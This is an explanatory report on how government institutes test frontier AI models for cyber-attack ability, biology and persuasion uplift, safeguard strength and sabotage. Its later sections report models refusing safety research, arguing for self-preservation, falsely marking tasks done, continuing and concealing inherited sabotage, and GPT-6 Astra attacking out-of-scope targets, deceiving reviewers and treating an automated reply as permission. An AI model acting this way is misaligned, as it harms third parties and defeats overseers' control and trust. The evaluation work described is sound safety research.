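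By May the tasks were becoming too easy for the method to measure the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too once AISI lifted the token limit. Both models were well above the earlier trend, but AISI couldn't say by how much, because estimating h requires tasks that a model sometimes fails. When a model passes nearly everything, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 fit the results about equally well. AISI kept the low token limit partly to produce some failures, and accepted that the results would understate what the models could do with more tokens.

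### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines that tests whether a model can combine separate skills into a complete attack. The model has to plan, remember what it has found and recover when something fails. AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small company.

The model receives an attacking computer with standard security tools and some initial access to the network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), its task is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. A run can use up to 100 million tokens. Full success means reaching the end, but testers also count completed steps so they can compare models that fail.

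In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

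AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview from Anthropic. This version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. With only ten attempts, luck could account for some of the rise on The Last Ones, but completing Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, also in three of ten attempts. By then Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release, and some sceptics argued that the company was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI, a research group, one of their arguments was that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

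The sceptics' argument is a good reason not to treat range scores as forecasts of damage. It is weaker evidence about ability, because safeguards may stop ordinary users from getting this kind of help, and criminals take time to adopt new tools. The Last Ones was much easier than many real targets. AISI had planted a route through the network for the model to find. There were no defenders, few of the usual defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

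### Zero Energy

AISI designed its next major test to deal with some of these gaps. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a range for testing whether models can find their own way into a company network that its builders tried to secure. AISI built the range over five months with the American security firm SpecterOps, and nobody planted a route into the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

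The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the network's protections, including a separate computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines. The model started on an attacking computer that could reach the network, but it had no login details or internet access. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and it proved success by recovering a protected administrator credential. AISI gave it this objective and no further guidance.

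AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

The newer Astra model was also faster, with a median run that took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) opens with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect, though $168 is still very little for about 15 hours of skilled work.

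The models' methods may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones didn't work. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, but each of those had a planted route, which gave models little reason to do research. Earlier models may therefore have had more of this ability than they showed. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network the Astra models faced, which suggests that the ability did improve between them.

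### What the Zero Energy result supports

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the result holds for attackers who have bypassed them or never faced them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards than before on higher-risk cyber requests, and kept a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it monitors. The success rate of an ordinary customer with bad intentions is therefore unknown, but almost certainly far below 12 out of 12.

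The configuration error weakens the result more. A mistake in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI had intended the test to include these outer defences. The models still had no login details, but they started in much the same position as an attacker who already has some access to the internal network.

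Zero Energy measured whether the models can get from a foothold to full control of the research systems, not whether they can break into a hardened network from outside. The finding is still serious because attackers often get a foothold by other means, such as a stolen password or a careless employee. The Last Ones also gave its models some access at the start, so the two ranges are more alike in this respect than AISI planned. The next version of Zero Energy will test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

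The other large gap is that no security team watched the network or responded to an attack, although the range had automated protection on its machines. GPT-6.2 Astra worked for a median of more than 15 hours, during which a good team might have noticed it and cut it off. That possibility is worth taking seriously because Irregular's scores show that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than the model that failed Zero Energy. However, no one asked the models to avoid detection. A model that can design experiments to get through a network might also find ways to avoid detection if its success depended on it.

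Unlike a typical company, the simulated one also had no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. Some of these differences make a real network harder to attack, because there is more to search, while others make it easier, because users and neglected machines are often the weakest points. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that isolates passwords and other secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation. This could have affected the results, because the goal was to recover a credential.

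AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of the models' ability, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve their performance. But the success rate could fall below 100% against real companies, where a model may face intact perimeter defences and a security team.

OpenAI's highest category for cyber risk is "Critical". A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The rating therefore depends heavily on what counts as "hardened". OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", and AISI says its results support that rating.

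Zero Energy is good evidence for most of the second condition. The models had only a broad goal and no prepared route, and they developed new techniques. Whether they attacked a hardened target is more debatable, given the router error and the missing defenders. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra against a range of targets and found that it could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that its successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Irregular's standard for a hardened target was higher than the one Zero Energy met in practice. For a company deciding how much to restrict a model, the cautious rating still seems sensible, because underrating the model could do much more harm than overrating it.

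Attacks on real organisations so far look more like The Last Ones than Zero Energy. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using known weaknesses. AI let them work faster, more cheaply and at a larger scale, but the agency said that their AI agents' tools gave them no new capability. Organisations with poor basic security are therefore at risk from models well below the level of GPT-6.2 Astra. The results on Zero Energy give better-protected organisations a reason to prepare.

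### When every run succeeds

A cyber range separates models best when they succeed on only some attempts. The Last Ones separated models well for several months, as average progress rose from 16 steps to 22 and full solutions rose from three in ten attempts to six in ten. Zero Energy was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and too easy for both Astra models, so success rates alone don't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to solving it or which Astra model is more capable.

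Perfect scores also leave some doubt about reliability. A model with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed in all 12 attempts of a 12-attempt test about 7% of the time.

Testers can still learn from the time, money and tokens each success took. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of GPT-6 Astra's median time and about 40% of its median spending. Time depends partly on how fast the developer's computers run, and spending depends on its prices, so the number of tokens is usually a steadier measure of effort. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. Testers can also cut the token budget until some runs fail, which lets them compare models again if, for example, one still succeeds with ten million tokens and another needs fifty million.

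The records of each run contain more information than the score. Testers can compare the routes a model took to see whether it found one weakness 12 times or several different ones. If it always used the same weakness, the test network's builders can repair it and run the test again. Testers can also count the actions that would have triggered an alert, which gives a rough idea of how long the model would have lasted against a defender monitoring the network.

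Testers could also make the target harder one step at a time. They could correct the router error, then restore the missing Windows protection, then add a security team, running the same model after each change. The drop in success would show how much each defence helps, which is more useful to a company protecting a network than the model's rank. AISI has said it wants ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy supplied the security software but no one to respond to attacks.

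Testers may not have enough time to build harder targets. According to Thesis9, AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for a while, but the models solved it the first time it was used. The institute has raised its forecasts several times this year and sees no sign of a slowdown. If the next range also takes five months to build, new models may well be able to solve it before it opens.

Saturated tests also change the argument a developer can make for releasing a model. In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system is safe because it cannot carry out cyber attacks. If a model fails the hardest available range, that gives the argument some support. Once a model passes every time, the developer has to show instead that the model's safeguards will hold and that the developer can control who uses the version without safeguards.

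## Measuring help with biology and chemistry, and the power to persuade

In a cyber range, the model carries out the attack itself, and a program checks whether it worked. Biology and chemistry don't allow that kind of test, because a person has to do the laboratory work and no government will ask volunteers to make a weapon. Testers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task.

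They can't learn this from a model's own score, because uplift is the gap between what people achieve with the model and without it. A model might answer 90% of a set of biology questions correctly and add nothing for a student who would have found the same answers online. It might also add nothing for a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or can't tell when an answer is wrong. A model with a mediocre score could still help a great deal if it got that beginner past an obstacle that stops most people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

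### From exam questions to laboratory problems

Written questions are the easiest test to run. AISI has two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory technique, scientific software and general knowledge. People with relevant PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022 and overtook them in early 2024. By the end of 2025, the best model's score was 60% above the experts'. AISI described performance in chemistry as catching up quickly.

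These gaps are relative to the baseline. A score 60% above 38% is about 61%, so the best model still lost roughly four marks in ten. The baseline is also easier to beat than "PhD-level" suggests. AISI counted four years or more in biosecurity policy as equivalent experience, and people in such jobs may do little laboratory work. A PhD covers a narrow field, too, so most specialists will struggle with a wide-ranging set of questions. A model that outscores them does well across a very broad range of topics, but it may still answer questions about viruses less accurately than a virologist would.

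A harder test is to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, which takes a human expert several hours. AISI asks models for protocols for dual-use procedures, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, and two grading models score the results out of ten. A protocol that scores below five lacks at least one essential component and would fail. AISI checked a selection of protocols in a laboratory to find out whether the scores were valid. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

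AISI has also run this test with people. Non-experts who wrote a protocol with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2.8 to 7.9, which is strong evidence of a difference. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The result would mean a success rate of 54% with AI if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, and 82% if 50% had.

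The result is also weak evidence of what the participants learned. If a model can write a feasible protocol alone, anybody can ask for one and copy out the answer without knowing how to follow it.

Troubleshooting questions, which are about what to do when an experiment has gone wrong, come closer to laboratory work. Experts scored 44% on AISI's biology questions of this kind and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024. By December 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested beat them, and the best scored almost 90% higher than they did. Models overtook the experts in mid-2025 on AISI's questions with photographs, such as one of a dish of bacteria that a novice can't interpret. Photographs matter because a beginner often can't describe a problem in words.

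Models are weaker at deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the scoring criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it. These models may therefore help experts more than beginners, who probably couldn't supply such hints themselves. But the test is small, each agent tried each task once, and the scoring rewards agreement with the original laboratory, which may have passed over equally good options.

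### How an uplift study works

Researchers need a randomised trial to measure uplift itself. The American testing centre's draft guidance on uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November as SP 2400-801. Trials by other researchers already make the basic steps clear.

The researchers begin by describing the person they are worried about, such as a lone beginner with little money. They then choose a harmless task that requires similar skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recommend a task that stays safe even when a participant gets it wrong, and that few people can finish without AI. If most of the comparison group succeeds, the AI group has little room to do better. They also suggest splitting the task into independent parts, so that someone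 who fails one part can still attempt the next and the researchers can see which parts the model helps with.

Before the trial starts, the researchers decide what counts as success, work out how many people they need and register the plan publicly. Otherwise they could measure ten things and report whichever one came out best.

They then assign participants to two groups at random. If people chose their own group, the keenest or most confident might all pick the AI, and their success would be wrongly credited to the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assigned participants using random numbers that NIST broadcasts publicly, so that anyone could check that nobody had tampered with the assignments. Both groups get the same laboratory, materials and time, as well as the internet, since a real attacker already has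 a search engine. Only one group gets the model. As in other capability tests, the researchers must decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on.

Participants inevitably know whether they have an AI model, but the people who score their work shouldn't, so Hong and colleagues mixed the samples from both groups before assessment. They also counted everyone who was in the trial at the start, including people who dropped out. Comparing only those who stayed would be unfair if frustrated participants left one group more often than the other.

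### Why small trials settle little

Suppose 40 people attempt a task with AI and 24 succeed, while 16 of another 40 succeed without it. The success rates are 60% and 40%, so the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points. To see how much of this could be luck, the researchers calculate the standard error of the difference:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 40) ≈ 0.11, or 11 points

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives a range from −1.5 to 41.5 points. The model may have doubled the success rate or had no effect. Using the same data from 80 people, a newspaper could report that AI raised success by half, and a company could report no statistically significant effect.

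The second report would be the more dangerous one if readers took it to mean that the model is safe. If the true uplift were 20 points, a trial with 40 people in each group would still fail to reach significance more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the researchers would need nearly 100 people in each group. The interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, so halving its width takes four times as many people.

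### Trials in real laboratories

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran their study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that paid for the work from its research funds. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

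On the first attempt, three people in the AI group finished, compared with one in the group without AI. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The researchers detected the protein itself in three samples from the AI group and two from the other group. If the model made no difference, a split at least as favourable to the AI group as four to three would still occur by chance about half the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any gap between the groups.

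The researchers called the study a pilot and didn't claim to have shown uplift. They argued that future studies should concentrate on how AI changes people's work, because participants differ too much for ordinary significance tests to be useful. Their observations give this some support. In an early version of the study, a model that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate alone would not have revealed this problem. The problem also suggests that developers could limit misuse by having models refuse to give instructions for particular machines. But to decide how dangerous a model is, a government also needs to measure whether people succeed more often with it.

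Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Two charitable funders and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, paid for it, with no government money. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence but used harmless materials. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block help with dangerous biology.

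The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers said in Active Site's blog post *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that this gave them "some confidence there was not a large effect".

Whether that is right depends on what "large" means. In percentage points, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 6, which rules out the 22-point gain the researchers designed the trial to detect. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have more than doubled a beginner's small chance of success. The percentage-point range can reassure someone worried about one particular novice, but the ratio matters more to a government worried about thousands of people trying.

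The trial had so little statistical power because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group to succeed, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12%. Los Alamos had nearly the opposite problem, because most people could manage its task without AI. A good task has to be nearly impossible without AI and achievable with it, and researchers can't be sure a task qualifies until they have paid for a trial.

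The partial results look better for the AI. People who had it got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. With AI, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

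Novices gain far more from AI when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Most of the novices with AI reported no difficulty getting around the models' safeguards.

One explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went through the participants' conversations and found a simpler explanation, that the models had often given wrong advice (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers.

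This makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to current models. Better models would have changed little if the main obstacle had been poor manual skill, but if it was bad advice, developers have already removed part of that obstacle. A repeat of the trial today might then well find a larger effect, though its size is uncertain because better advice helps only people who can carry it out.

AISI's own laboratory research suggests a real benefit, though it has published few details. In December 2025 it reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The first finding, as AISI states it, includes no comparison with people who lacked AI. The second may reflect motivation, since determined participants will ask more questions and work harder. In Hong's trial, heavier use of AI did not predict success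 in the cell task.

Governments can commission trials with about 150 people. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by AISI, was a randomised trial of how much AI helps attackers below expert level, in which 157 people attempted security challenges. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026, far too long to fit between a model's arrival for testing and its release. To avoid this delay, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large trials, finding out exactly where AI helps people, and turning those points into automatic tests for every new model. The automatic tests would need regular checks against new trials, because people's skill with AI is changing too.

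### Specialised biological tools

Besides chatbots, scientists use AI models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, to predict or design molecules. These tools offer little to a beginner but could extend what a trained biologist can do, so a trial with novices would miss most of their risk. On 26 October 2026 the AI Security Institute published two studies of ways to prevent misuse of these tools.

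*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* concerns managed access, in which a developer gives a tool only to approved users. Scientists normally publish a description of how a tool works, even when they restrict access to it. The institute tested whether leading coding agents could re-create published tools from limited information about them. The more easily an agent can do this, the less protection an approval process offers and the more the published description matters. A rebuilt tool would pose the same risk only if it performed about as well as the original, and its user would still need the biological training to act on its output.

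The other study, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, tested whether developers can make a protein model safer by removing hazardous material from its training data. This approach is attractive for open-weight models because users can remove other safeguards but can't easily recover knowledge the model never had. The institute found that filtering reduced the unwanted abilities and largely spared the useful ones. But the protection did not necessarily last after fine-tuning, in which someone trains the released model further on their own data.

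Filtering therefore makes misuse harder but not impossible. An attacker would need suitable data and enough expertise to train the model, which excludes many people but probably not a well-equipped laboratory. The result applies to protein models. A general chatbot might behave differently because it can piece together an answer from many harmless sources.

### Persuasion

Researchers can measure a model's power to persuade directly, without using a harmless substitute. They can ask people for their opinion on a political issue, let them talk to a model that argues for one side, and ask again. A control group gives its opinion without having that conversation. The difference between the two groups' opinions is the model's effect.

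AISI's largest published work of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. With so many participants, the researchers could measure effects of a point or two on a 100-point scale of agreement, which would be too small to detect in a trial the size of Hong's.

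Some participants read a short written argument by a model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than the written argument, depending on the model. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, a conversation moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

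In the experiments, tailoring arguments to people's personal details made little difference to how persuasive a model was, though many people had feared that chatbots would manipulate voters this way. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Both worked largely by getting the model to make more factual claims in the conversation. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

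That last finding matters most for judging harm. Good arguments and accurate information also change minds, so a change of opinion isn't harmful in itself. It is much more worrying if people change their minds because of false claims, and if a developer can make a model more persuasive through training that makes such claims more common. Because the training mattered more than the model's size, a government that tests only the biggest models could miss a smaller one that a political campaign has trained to persuade.

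These comparisons don't show whether a model is more persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study by AISI and the University of Oxford. The AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The donations are stronger evidence than a change on a rating scale, because people can say they agree without meaning it, but donating costs them money. The donations also make the result easier to apply to fraud, where the aim is to persuade someone to hand over money.

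Outside an experiment, the hardest part of persuasion may be getting someone to listen. Study participants have agreed to a conversation, but a voter can close the window after the first message or never open it. A model's effect on an election would also depend on how many people talked to it and what they heard from the other side's models. The experiments therefore measure how persuasive a model is once it has someone's attention, and they probably overstate how much it would change public opinion.

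## Testing safeguards and unwanted behaviour

Tests of a model's capabilities in hacking, biology or persuasion do not measure how hard it is to make the model give help its developer has forbidden, or what it does without being asked that its user does not want. Testers need separate experiments for safeguards and for unwanted behaviour, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model might refuse every request about weapons but delete a user's files to finish a job faster.

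### Expert effort as a measure of safeguards

AISI tests a model's safeguards by having experts look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting the model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. Universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, matter most because an attacker doesn't need to find a new one for each question. AISI records how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak that makes the model comply at a high rate.

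A measure that is easier to collect is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a known attack, which CAISI used to compare DeepSeek's models with American ones. But a developer can get a perfect score by blocking the known attack while the model remains vulnerable to new ones. The time experts need to get past the safeguards is harder to manipulate, because they can change their approach when an attack stops working.

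The best safeguards now take much longer to defeat. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes a rise from minutes to several hours across multiple model generations. AISI's detailed comparison is weak evidence about the industry as a whole because it covers only two unnamed systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects.

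However, the same report found that some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. It was often much easier to get models to answer requests outside biology, and they answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, did worst. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and differences in general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

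Seven hours is about one working day for one expert. That would stop most casual users, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer, but it would be only a minor obstacle to a hostile state. The work also has to be done only once, because whoever finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and others can use it until the developer notices and blocks it. Expert time may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and such an attack depends more on computing power than on hours of skilled work.

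The time needed for a jailbreak does not measure how dangerous the answers are. AISI's jailbreaks extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, but only an uplift study can measure how much such answers would help a novice.

### When testers find no weakness

By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. As safeguards improve, testers will sometimes run out of time before they find one, and a developer may then be tempted to call its safeguards unbroken.

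Some simple mathematics shows how little that would prove. Suppose experts find weaknesses at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

P(none found) = exp(−λT)

This falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without a discovery, testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/T. After 300 hours, the rate could still be about one discovery per 100 hours. At that rate, a thousand hostile users who each spent an hour trying would make about ten discoveries between them. The formula also assumes that attackers are no better than the testers, which favours the developer.

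Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. Its predecessor resisted 96.23%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have about an 88% chance of getting through at least once. In another test, OpenAI accounts for this by giving the attacker a limited number of attempts and counting a success for the model only if it resists all of them.

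Safeguards that an expert can defeat are still worth having. AISI argues that they give companies time to repair their software and governments time to prepare, because cheaper and less protected models take a while to catch up with the leading ones. In December 2025, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so the delay may not last much longer than that.

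### Sabotage of safety research

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including research on making future models safe. A model that deliberately did this work badly could leave unnoticed flaws in later models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for such sabotage in Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

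The testers told each model that it was a research assistant inside a leading AI company. Its task was to monitor, change or improve the behaviour of an AI model, for example by writing training examples that would make the model less inclined to preserve itself. The testers varied the aim and method of the research, whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. Every scenario gave the assistant opportunities to do the job badly on purpose.

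The company and its staff were simulated. The test used an open-source program called Petri, in which a separate AI model played the user and made up the output of the assistant's tools. If the assistant refused or mentioned a test, that model could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. An automated grader then searched the transcripts for sabotage.

The grader flagged a small share of the transcripts. People reviewed a sample of these and found that every one was a false alarm, usually because the model had a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. The researchers therefore found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

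This is real but limited evidence of good behaviour. The researchers had little to tune the grader on because there was no confirmed case of sabotage, and checking flagged transcripts doesn't reveal what the grader missed. They also acknowledge that a model might commit sabotage only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. Refusals depended most on the aim of the research. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 sometimes argued that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances, or that models should be free to report wrongdoing when they thought it appropriate. They also objected to taking part in their own training without human approval. Yet they refused about as often when the research concerned a different model, so a wish to avoid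 being changed or replaced probably doesn't explain most of the refusals.

When the two models worked without a user, they often marked the task as finished before attempting it. In some cases they did the work after two or three automatic reminders. Sonnet 4.5 also declined to help the researchers format text that described the study's scenarios.

A refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because a company can see it and give the work to someone else. Refusals are still a problem if they delay research meant to keep AI under human control. The refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish these from refusals a cautious developer may want, such as when a model asks for human approval before it helps retrain itself.

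AISI published a follow-up on 27 April 2026, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which tested four newer Claude models across 297 scenarios. It again found no spontaneous sabotage. Refusals had almost disappeared in the two most recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

In a harder test in the follow-up, AISI gave each model a work history in which sabotage had already begun, as if the model had started it, and checked whether the model corrected the problem or carried on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. When it continued sabotage that the reasoning in the history had discussed, its own reasoning did not match the work it presented to the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet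 4.6.

AISI never saw Mythos Preview start sabotage, so the 7% does not estimate how often it would. The figure matters because companies run several models together, and one may take over unfinished work from another. The test could mislead if a model notices that someone has inserted text into its history, because the model may then be reacting to the insertion and not to the situation the testers wanted to study. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, investigates whether models can recognise such insertions.

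### GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks

AISI used the sabotage scenarios to look for behaviour it had not yet seen. Its study of GPT-6 Astra followed real cases, including a July 2026 incident in which agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. Before OpenAI released the model on 3 September, AISI tested whether it would do something similar.

In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers asked Astra only to complete a cyber security evaluation. They used Petri to simulate everything outside the model, so nothing Astra did could reach a real computer. They also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block unsanctioned attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

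GPT-6 Astra often attacked targets that were not part of its task. It completed supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of scenarios. In a typical run, Astra tried to get harmful code into an outside software project and deceived the simulated people reviewing the code.

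These figures count completed attacks, so they reflect both a model's inclination to attack and its ability to finish. Part of the difference between Astra and Sol could be that Astra is better at completing attacks. But greater skill doesn't explain why Astra chose targets outside its task or deceived people to reach them.

The model's treatment of permission is just as worrying. It often requested permission before attacking, but the only possible reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written it. It also justified attacks by claiming that they would do no harm, that no rule forbade them or that it had no other way to finish the task.

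AISI then took the ten scenarios that had produced attacks most often and told the model more plainly that anything not listed was off limits. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This drop is too large to be explained by the selection of scenarios alone, though some may have looked bad only by chance. Even if those ten scenarios were really no worse than average, the average rate of 29.2% would have produced about 14 attacks in 49 runs.

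Companies that use agents should therefore state the limits of a task explicitly, but they can't rely on instructions alone. Four attacks in 49 runs is about 8%, but with so few runs, the true rate in those scenarios could plausibly be between 3% and 19%.

### Evaluation awareness

According to AISI, the main limitation of the Astra study is that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or belief that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by counting how often a model mentions the possibility unprompted, or by showing it a transcript and asking whether it came from a test.

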